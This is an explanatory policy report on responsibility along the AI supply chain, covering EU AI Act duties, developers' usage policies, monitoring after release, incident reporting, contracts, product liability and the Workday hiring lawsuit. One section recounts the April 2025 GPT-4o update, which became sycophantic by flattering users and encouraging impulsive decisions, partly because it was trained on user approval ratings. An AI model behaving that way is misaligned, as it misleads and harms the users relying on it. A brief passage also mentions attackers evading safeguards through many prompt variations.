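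Article 25(2) is also awkwardly drafted. Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role once another firm takes over. But the rest of the wording suggests that lawmakers meant to remove only the duty to help. They also wrote in the Act's preamble that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk ones, unless the Act provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*). A court might therefore interpret the exception narrowly.

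The European Commission has proposed a stricter approach to the related question of whether a system is high-risk. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful, without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, is presumed to intend those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing effectively promote them.

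Adam Leon Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) states one reading in its title. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out another, in which the user decides what a general-purpose system is for and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The two readings are hard to reconcile, because if ranking applicants was already part of a general-purpose assistant's intended purpose, a retailer that uses it to rank applicants has not changed that purpose.

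Applying the Commission's draft to the example gives four outcomes:

| How the provider presents its system | High-risk from the start? | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant with no consistent limits | Yes | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| A general assistant whose terms forbid recruitment but whose advertising shows it | Yes | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
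| A tool for writing advertisements, with no mention of high-risk use | Probably not | Help for a retailer that turns it into a recruitment tool |
| A general assistant with high-risk use clearly ruled out in all its materials | No | No duty to help the retailer |

The provider of a general assistant therefore has a strong reason to rule out high-risk use everywhere, whether or not it expects customers to obey. Suppose 2,000 retailers use the assistant to rank applicants anyway, and the provider's records clearly show this. In its general principles on intended purpose, the Commission looks at how the provider describes and promotes the system, and does not mention whether the provider enforces the exclusion. The provider could keep the subscription income without the high-risk duties or the duty to help. Applicants might be worse off than if the provider had allowed the use and supported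 it properly.

A provider can therefore shed duties by prohibiting a use, even if the use continues. Financial regulators give manufacturers less room to do this. In Australia, a manufacturer must take reasonable steps to keep sales consistent with its target market, and it cannot ignore warning signs in its own records, as the American Express case showed. The EU could similarly let a provider rely on the opt-out only while it takes reasonable steps against forbidden uses it knows or ought to know about. Neither the Act nor the Commission's draft includes this condition. It would add some work for honest providers, but much less than documenting their systems for every high-risk use.

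The three developers' current policies would probably not trigger the opt-out for recruitment, because all three allow that use with some human involvement. Google's ban on medical advice is closer to a clear exclusion, but it covers only one field. Any of the three developers could add a wider ban before the high-risk duties for recruitment start in December 2027.

The rules may also become clearer by then. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July, and the European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, though neither document will bind the courts.

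### Are usage policies specific, enforced and followed?

Anthropic's policy has become more specific. In 2025, the company limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses, according to its *Usage policy update*. An integrator could have argued that a CV-screening tool was outside the rules because only the retailer's recruiters saw its output. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy covers anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation and names the decisions that count, such as setting a worker's shifts or ranking applications for a flat.

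OpenAI has clarified its rule on professional advice, partly by narrowing it. Its earlier terms banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a professional, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A tenant who asked ChatGPT about an eviction notice might have broken that rule. Since 20 November 2026, the ban has covered people who build or offer tools that give others such advice. This puts the duty on the firm that can hire a lawyer. OpenAI has still not defined "appropriate" involvement, so the firm doesn't know whether the lawyer must read every answer or only approve the tool's design.

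Other rules remain hard to apply. OpenAI bans the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on personal traits. A CV-screening tool evaluates individuals, and a recruiter might well call reliability or leadership a personal trait. OpenAI presumably did not mean to ban all such tools, because it separately allows high-stakes employment decisions with human review, but an integrator has to infer this without guidance.

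More is known about how developers can enforce their policies than about how often they do. Anthropic can warn customers, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it offers an appeal. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. It also stores prompts from paying API customers for a limited time to detect violations. None of the three policies states how many integrators lost access for skipping a human review or failing to tell people about the AI.

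Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest recent case of a developer insisting on its restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Anthropic kept its terms even though this put government business at risk. But the dispute was about what the contract should allow, so it is poor evidence of how well developers catch customers who quietly break the rules.

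Outsiders also can't tell from published policies what every customer may do. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for partners. Investment firms also sell products outside the target market for good reasons, but European distributors must report some of those sales to the product's manufacturer. An AI developer could publish the number and type of its exceptions without naming the customers.

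Establishing whether integrators follow the rules is even harder. A developer may be able to tell from its API traffic that a tool is ranking CVs, but not what the recruiter does next. The most useful evidence would come from integrators and deployers, who could report how many recommendations the tool made, how many a reviewer changed and how long each review took. If reviewers approved 9,990 of 10,000 rejections after eight seconds each, the reviews would provide almost no safeguard. None of the three policies requires integrators to report such figures. ASIC found a similar gap among Australian manufacturers that accepted distributors' general assurances without following up.

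### Broad descriptions and narrow ones

A sceptic could object that a description of permitted uses will be either too broad to guide integrators or so narrow that it prevents useful work. An integrator learns nothing from a rule against breaking the law. But Google's age rule excludes a maths tutor for 15-year-olds, and its medical rule excludes a hospital tool even if a doctor checks every suggestion.

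Competition reduces the harm from narrow rules, because the hospital can go to Anthropic or OpenAI, which allow medical uses with a professional involved. But competition also gives developers a reason to relax rules that drive customers away, so it doesn't reliably produce good rules.

Developers could group uses by the hazard they share, much as ESMA lets manufacturers cluster similar products. They would not need to describe 10,000 applications separately if most of them raise the same few problems. Anthropic already does something like this by applying the same two safeguards to advice and decisions in all 11 of its high-risk areas, and different ones to machinery that could injure someone.

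These groups may be too broad. A doctor can often recognise a dangerous dose from one patient's notes, but a recruiter can't recognise discrimination from one application. If a tool puts forward 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones, each decision may look reasonable alone, and the pattern appears only in the totals. For recruitment, lending and housing, a developer could therefore require integrators to compare results between groups of people as well as provide human review. ESMA's test for a cluster, that it should produce nearly the same result as separate assessments, would have exposed this difference.

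The other reply is to let the integrator define the use within limits that the developer sets. The developer might allow recruitment tools only with human review, notice to applicants and a test for bias. The integrator would then specify that its tool ranks applicants for shop and warehouse jobs, that recruiters read every CV before rejecting anyone, and that customers may not use it for promotions or dismissals. This resembles the relationship between a potential and an actual target market. The arrangement would add little paperwork in the EU, where the integrator will have to state a high-risk tool's intended purpose anyway.

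OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer would struggle to approve every application in advance. It could instead require a short declaration only from integrators in the high-risk groups, and check a sample of the declarations. Some integrators would describe their tools dishonestly, just as some investors answer questionnaires dishonestly to get a product they want. But the developer would have a clear reason to end access if a declaration was false, and could use honest declarations to decide which faults to warn integrators about.

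This arrangement depends on continuing contact between the two firms. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never speak to its developer, and a developer that restricts uses in the licence can lose its exemption from the EU's documentation duties. The developer can still publish advice on high-risk uses without making it a condition of the licence. The integrator would then have to set its own limits, and the developer could not enforce them by contract.

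## Monitoring a model after release

After release, a model's developer may see millions of conversations but rarely learns what happened to the people involved. A deployer hears complaints but handles too few conversations to notice a rare fault. The EU's AI Act requires some of these firms to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, but their contracts largely determine how they share information with each other.

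### What each firm can see

The table shows what each firm would normally see if a retailer used a model to screen job applicants. The host is the company whose servers run the model, and it may be a cloud company or the developer. Contracts can change what any of these firms sees.

| Release route | Developer | Host | Integrator | Deployer (the retailer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Prompts, outputs, account details, complaints made in the app | Often the developer | None | Its recruiters' work, applicants' complaints, hiring decisions |
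| API from the developer | Prompts, outputs, the integrator's account | Often the developer | The whole application and its customers' fault reports | Applicants' complaints, hiring decisions |
| API through a cloud company | What its agreement with the host allows | Prompts, outputs, the integrator's account | The same as above | The same as above |
| API with zero retention | Prompts and outputs, only while the model handles the request | The same as the developer | Whatever it records itself | The same as above |
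| Open weights | Nothing, unless someone reports it | What its contract allows, if the integrator rents servers | Prompts, outputs, fault reports | The same as above |

An applicant who thinks the tool treated her unfairly will complain to the retailer. The developer hears about it only if the retailer tells the integrator and the integrator passes it on.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a screening tool is fair, because unfair rejections are hard to detect. A rejected applicant doesn't know who got the job or how the tool ranked her, and the retailer never finds out how well she would have done the work.

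A CV is also personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each firm needs a legal ground for storing it and may keep it only as long as the purpose requires. This protects applicants, but the records needed to investigate a fault may no longer exist.

### Zero retention and its replacement

Many business customers go further and sign a zero-retention contract. Under such a contract for its coding tool, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after processing them, except to comply with the law or combat misuse (*Zero data retention*). Anthropic also excludes some features from these contracts. For example, it keeps files that a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

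A developer with such a contract can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare today's requests with yesterday's. Someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, each of which looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models from June 2026, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic held the data for its direct customers, while Amazon and Google kept it in their own clouds for customers of their model-hosting services.

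CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they could not use the models on these terms, and that storing the data would breach privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The legal claim is too broad, since the GDPR allows retention for a legitimate and limited purpose. But a law firm also owes its clients confidentiality, and it may reasonably not want another company to hold their documents for a month.

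In September, Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Any warning goes to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*.

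The compromise still allows requests to be compared over time, which zero retention prevents. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams at regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. Unless those teams report back, Anthropic's staff may not learn which warnings were right. European distributors often waited for manufacturers to ask before reporting on sales, and a busy security team might do the same. The system is also built to detect attackers, so it would not flag a CV-screening tool that ranked older applicants too low.

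### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers can learn a good deal about how people use a model without having staff read what they typed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced Anthropic's method, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out its main steps:

1. A language model processes each conversation in a sample and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out names and other identifying details.
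2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A second language model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another check looks for personal information that has slipped into the descriptions.

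Researchers receive the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. For multiple-choice questions, the system skips the grouping and counts the answers.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which Anthropic let three outside research teams design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. People were most likely to bring Claude these tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

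This is useful evidence about the high-risk areas in usage policies, but the pilot covered only individual users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the pilot included no data from API customers or the company's business plans, so it could not have covered a retailer's CV-screening tool built on the API.

The method can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 50,000 would appear about five times in a sample of 250,000. With a minimum group size of 50, the system would discard those five or absorb them into a larger group about something else. The developer would need a sample of about 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 cases. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect users' privacy, which will make rare faults harder to find this way.

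A developer can monitor a model better if it already knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules. If that figure comes from the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one. The estimate is precise enough to show that such requests are rare on Claude, but not to show whether they doubled from one month to the next.

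The wording of a question can mislead researchers too. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. In Anthropic's example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. Researchers can't check for such errors in the original conversations, so the outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people use AI more casually there, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data.

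Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and could not. However, Annamalai and colleagues found that the method can leak sensitive information despite its privacy protections, which have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) presents an alternative that provides such a guarantee, partly by reporting only keywords that several conversations share. This makes it safer for users, but probably no better at finding a fault that only a few of them have encountered.

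### Why firms need to pool what they see

Some faults are too rare for any one deployer to recognise. Suppose 200 deployers use applications built on the same model, each deployer handles 5,000 conversations a month, and a fault harms someone in one of every 50,000 conversations.

| | One deployer | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cases a month | 0.1 | 20 |
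| Average time between cases | 10 months | About a day and a half |

If the cases occur at random, about 60 of the 200 deployers will see none in a year, and about 72 will see exactly one. A manager who sees one strange error in a year will probably correct it and move on. Someone who received all 240 reports would have a good chance of finding the cause.

Pooling helps even if most cases go unreported. If deployers noticed and reported only one case in ten, the pool would receive two reports a month, which is still far more than any single deployer would see. The reports would need to describe the problem in shared terms and name the version of the model. Deployers would also have to report how many conversations they handled, because 20 cases in a million conversations is a much lower rate than 20 in 50,000.

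The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a case when it happens. That is reasonable for errors such as a tool inventing a criminal conviction. But discrimination shows up only in combined results, so to find it the firms would have to pool their complaints and also their results for different groups of applicants.

### What firms must report

The AI Act puts the main monitoring duty on the provider of a high-risk system, normally the integrator. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life, including information from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, then investigate and correct the problem. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and for serious disruption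 of critical infrastructure.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A CV-screening tool that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. These duties will matter in practice for recruitment tools from December 2027.

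Developers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories' first reports, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research, and make it easier for integrators and users to report them.

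These duties do not guarantee that a report reaches the model's developer. If the retailer discovers that its tool is discriminating, it must tell the integrator and the authorities. No reporting rule requires the integrator to tell the developer, even if the model caused the fault and nineteen other integrators could be selling tools with the same fault. The developer also has no incident-reporting duty if the model has no systemic risk.

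### Where information gets lost

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a legal analysis for the think tank CERRE, examines this gap. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to cooperate with the authorities, but it creates no similar duty between the firms in the chain. Suppliers have to help with an investigation only as far as Article 25(4), which covers written agreements between providers and suppliers, requires.

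Firms may not know who else is in the chain. An integrator that buys a ready-made AI assistant may never have dealt with the developer of the model inside it, and the developer may not know that anyone uses its model in recruitment. With software agents, the connection may exist only while the agent is working, for instance when it calls an outside search service. The search company doesn't know about this use, so it can hardly sign an agreement covering it.

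The integrator's records may also be incomplete. It must retain the logs it controls, but when it uses a model through an API, it typically cannot see the developer's logs. Schnurr suggests suppliers should tell integrators what they log and share relevant records when an integrator suspects a risk.

Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain through existing contracts, so that each firm deals with its own suppliers. The contracts should combine two methods, which the paper calls push and pull. A developer would push news of an update or a newly discovered fault to integrators, who would otherwise not know to ask. An integrator would pull information by asking the developer about a problem in its own application. Information should also go back to the developer, including reports of incidents in other systems that use the same model.

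This is more practical than asking every integrator to find and contract with every supplier. But if a report has to pass through four firms, any of them can fail to pass it on. Schnurr also proposes limiting duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would spare a search company responsibilities it could not foresee, but it would also exempt some model developers.

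CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the project, and companies like these would benefit from narrower duties on suppliers. The paper says its views are the author's own, and it acknowledges the main weakness of relying on contracts, which is that cooperation may fail once a serious incident occurs. It also suggests a shared database of incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. Such a database could pool reports from many integrators, which no single contract can do.

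### What developers publish

Outsiders can learn even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, scores 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Developers scored much higher for publishing their rules than for describing what happened after release.

| Subject | Average score | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
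|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and its enforcement | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 57% | 43% | 71% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on the last three subjects. IBM scored at least 80% on all of them and Writer at least 86%, so a company can disclose this information. However, IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and may find it easier to describe their customers than a company with hundreds of millions of individual users would.

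The scores measure disclosure, so a company that monitors its model carefully could still score badly if it keeps the results private. The impact score also covers things like the number of users and the products that contain the model. A developer could get full marks without publishing how many people its model had harmed.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell by 17 points from the previous year. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since more than half of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

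The results describe models from the first half of 2025, and some developers have published more since then, as Anthropic's pilot shows. The non-profit Partnership on AI now recommends that developers share usage data by sector and purpose, information about applications built on their models, and reports of incidents and policy violations. Its 2026 progress report drew on more than 150 sources to review 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

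### When an update should trigger a review

An investment fund usually changes slowly, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight for everyone who uses it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail.

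OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model tends to please them.

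OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

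This correction was fast partly because one company trained the model, ran the app and received the complaints. If the model had been inside 200 other firms' products, some of those firms would first have had to work out whether the fault was in the model or in their own software. An unannounced update makes that harder, because a firm that has changed nothing may not think to retest its product.

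OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good, and to announce even subtle updates. The AI Act requires a new compliance assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it does not list warning signs for smaller changes. Developers and integrators could agree on some in advance, as Australian manufacturers must do for financial products. The GPT-4o case suggests these:

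- The developer changes the training signals, standing instructions or safety filters, however minor the expected effect.
- Expert testers object, even if the automated tests look good.
- The new version changes more than an agreed number of results in the integrator's own tests.
- Several deployers report similar problems soon after an update.

The third would be especially useful in recruitment. An integrator could keep 1,000 sample CVs and run them through the old and new versions. Suppose each version shortlists 200 people, but 60 of the names are different. A check on the size of the shortlist would miss this change. A trigger set at 20 changed names would require the integrator to find out who had lost a place, and why, before its customers used the new version.

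### Patching, restricting and withdrawing a model

A developer that finds a fault in a model it hosts has three main ways to correct it. The right choice depends on how serious the harm is and how much other firms rely on the model.

| Correction | What the developer does | Main cost to dependent firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changes the standing instructions, filters or training | They must test again, and something that worked may stop working |
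| Restriction | Blocks a use or a customer, or sets a new condition for access | They lose a function or must meet the condition |
| Withdrawal | Removes a version, with or without restoring an older one | They must change models, test again and perhaps stop their service |

Patching a model's instructions is usually the cheapest fix for everyone, and OpenAI's patch took effect within hours. But the underlying model still has the fault, so the new instructions may not work in every conversation. Integrators also often write their own instructions, and a developer cannot easily predict how the two sets will combine.

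Restrictions are more reliable when the developer can identify the dangerous use, but they also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, was meant to help catch attackers, but it kept some hospitals and banks from using the models until the company changed its terms.

Withdrawing a model stops the fault most completely but disrupts dependent firms the most. If a developer withdraws a model halfway through a retailer's recruitment round, the integrator may have to switch to one that ranks people differently. To treat applicants fairly, the retailer would then have to run all 1,000 applications again, including those it had already rejected. Restoring an older version is less disruptive because integrators have used it before, but any faults the update had fixed will return.

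A developer could reduce these costs by keeping the previous version available and warning integrators before planned changes. An urgent fault may leave no time for a warning. An integrator can prepare by testing a second model. This costs money, but it makes the integrator less likely to keep using a faulty model for lack of an alternative.

None of these corrections reaches a downloaded copy. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can replace its own copy, but an integrator that runs the old version on its own servers will keep using it until someone there reads the developer's warning and acts. The integrator may also have changed the model so much that the correction no longer fits. The developer usually has no list of these firms, so it can't contact them directly or find out how many people the old version still affects.

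## Contracts, liability and compensation

Model developers' standard contracts leave integrators with most of the cost of an AI failure, but they do not bind an injured person who never signed one. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let people injured by faulty AI products claim from the integrator, the model developer or both. The directive will not cover someone who unfairly loses a job or a loan, and that person has fewer routes to compensation than a customer who bought an unsuitable investment.

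### What developers' contracts say

A supply contract can shift risk through warranties, which are promises about the product, and liability caps, which limit what one firm can owe the other. It can also include an indemnity, under which one firm pays if an outsider sues the other. Usage terms add tasks the customer must carry out.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the integrator must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate outputs. Each firm's liability to the other is generally capped at the fees the integrator paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits.

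OpenAI went a little further in its May 2025 business agreement, promising that the service would work broadly as its documentation described. The agreement had the same 12-month cap, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026 and also has a 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas.

Both developers will defend a customer against claims that the model or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, and Google Cloud offers similar cover. None of these indemnities covers injury or discrimination. Presumably the developers reason that they chose the training data, while the integrator chose the use. But a developer may be the only firm able to find a fault in how its model reads CVs, and the contract still leaves the integrator with most of the cost of such a fault.

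Integrators also indemnify developers. The 2025 OpenAI agreement required the customer to pay if a third party sued OpenAI over the customer's application. Read literally, this applied even if the model caused the harm. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data customers submit or about prohibited uses, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the law. However, a CV is submitted data, so some claims by job applicants could be covered.

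Similar terms now cover software agents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases. JPMorgan likewise makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### The integrator in the middle

The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) describes the integrator as the "squeezed middle" because its customers demand strong promises about privacy, copyright and compliance, but it may be unable to get the same promises from the model's developer.

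Suppose an integrator pays a developer €60,000 a year and sells its CV-screening tool to 40 retailers. A faulty model update leads to €900,000 in discrimination claims, which the retailers' contracts let them recover from the integrator. The integrator can recover at most €60,000 from the developer, and it may get nothing, because the developer could argue that these payments are an indirect loss. The integrator therefore loses at least €840,000 because of a fault it did not create.

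A developer that earns €60,000 from a customer can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for a use it barely sees. Without a cap, it would charge more or turn small customers away. But the size of the cap depends on what the customer paid, not on which firm could have prevented the fault. Changing suppliers may not help much, because 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, according to a March 2025 finding that State of AI, a secondary source, attributes to TermScout and Stanford CodeX.

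### Why an outsider is not bound

A contract generally binds only the firms that agreed to it. If a court awards a job applicant €100,000 against the developer, the developer can't reduce the award by citing the €60,000 liability cap in its contract with the integrator, because the applicant never accepted that cap. The contract matters afterwards, when the developer tries to recover the money from the integrator.

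The applicant still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as discrimination law or negligence. The EU is about to make claims for physical injuries considerably easier.

### A burn from a household robot

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old law covered products sold before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the text in May.

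The Directive defines software as a product. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. This use of "manufacturer" is unrelated to the term's meaning in financial regulation. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

Suppose an integrator builds a household robot on a general-purpose model. The robot fails to detect a visitor and spills boiling water on her, causing €30,000 of harm. She has no contract with anyone in the supply chain. To claim compensation, she must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that any firm was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

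The robot's maker is liable even if the fault was in the model. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective, since a component can be intangible. A model reached through an API probably counts as a component too, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work. If both firms are liable, the visitor can claim the full €30,000 from either. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. No contract can limit or exclude her rights.

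The developer can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the robot's design, or from instructions the robot's maker gave the developer. This defence should succeed if the model performed normally but the maker let the robot carry boiling water with no sensor to detect people. It should fail if the model could not recognise a person in an ordinary kitchen.

Many cases will fall between these. Suppose the model misses a person once in 100,000 attempts, the developer told the robot's maker this, and the maker added no second check. The developer could argue that its component was good enough and that the robot's design made the errors dangerous. Its case would be weaker if it had not disclosed the error rate. The defence may therefore encourage developers to share test results with integrators, something the AI Act does not expressly require.

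Developers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer would not qualify for this defence just because it had failed to test its own model. A firm also cannot avoid liability on the ground that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

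An integrator that builds a commercial robot on an exempt open-weight model remains liable for the whole robot, including the model. The visitor can still claim compensation, but the integrator cannot share the cost with the model's developer.

### Getting hold of the evidence

The visitor probably can't examine the robot's software. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require them to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

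The court must presume that the robot was defective if a firm fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor need only show that a defect, or its link to her burn, is likely. The firms can try to rebut these presumptions.

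Firms have to disclose only the evidence they have. If the developer supplied the model under a zero-retention contract and the robot kept no logs, there may be no record of what the model received before the accident. The presumptions would help the claimant, but she would have less chance of proving whether the model or the robot's design was at fault.

After paying the claimant, the robot's maker can try to recover money from the developer under national law. The Directive expressly upholds an agreement to waive this right only if the supplier of the faulty software was a small firm. It is unclear whether a large developer could still rely on its 12-month cap. Lawmakers may have left this case out deliberately, but national courts will probably have to decide.

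Member states have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive does not normally impose duties on private firms by itself, so until Austria passes a law, people injured there may have to rely on the old one, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

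### Harms outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, or financial loss that does not result from one of these harms. A rejected job applicant therefore cannot use its rules that help claimants with evidence unless the rejection caused a recognised illness.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025, would have filled part of this gap by easing the burden of proof in claims that a firm was at fault. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply is more convincing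 on preventing harm than on compensating for it, because the AI Act does not create a right to compensation.

### The Workday case

The most important current case on who is legally responsible for a hiring tool is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday in the United States. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

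American employment law also covers an employer's "agent". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its software put protected groups at a disadvantage. Mobley alleged that the software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she said, a spreadsheet's supplier would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

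In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants nationwide to join the age claim. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she largely refused to dismiss the amended claims, including one that the software used gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

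The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated or was in fact an agent. The rulings establish only that a supplier can face trial for decisions its customers delegated to it. Employers may also become involved, since the court has ordered Workday to produce its customer list. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of claims against employers and disputes over indemnities.

Chang, who favours holding suppliers liable, would base the test on how much recruiters rely on the software's output. If they almost never overrule a recommendation, the supplier has in effect made the decision. This test would stop a supplier from escaping liability by calling its rejections "recommendations", though an applicant would need the employer's records to prove how often recruiters overruled them.

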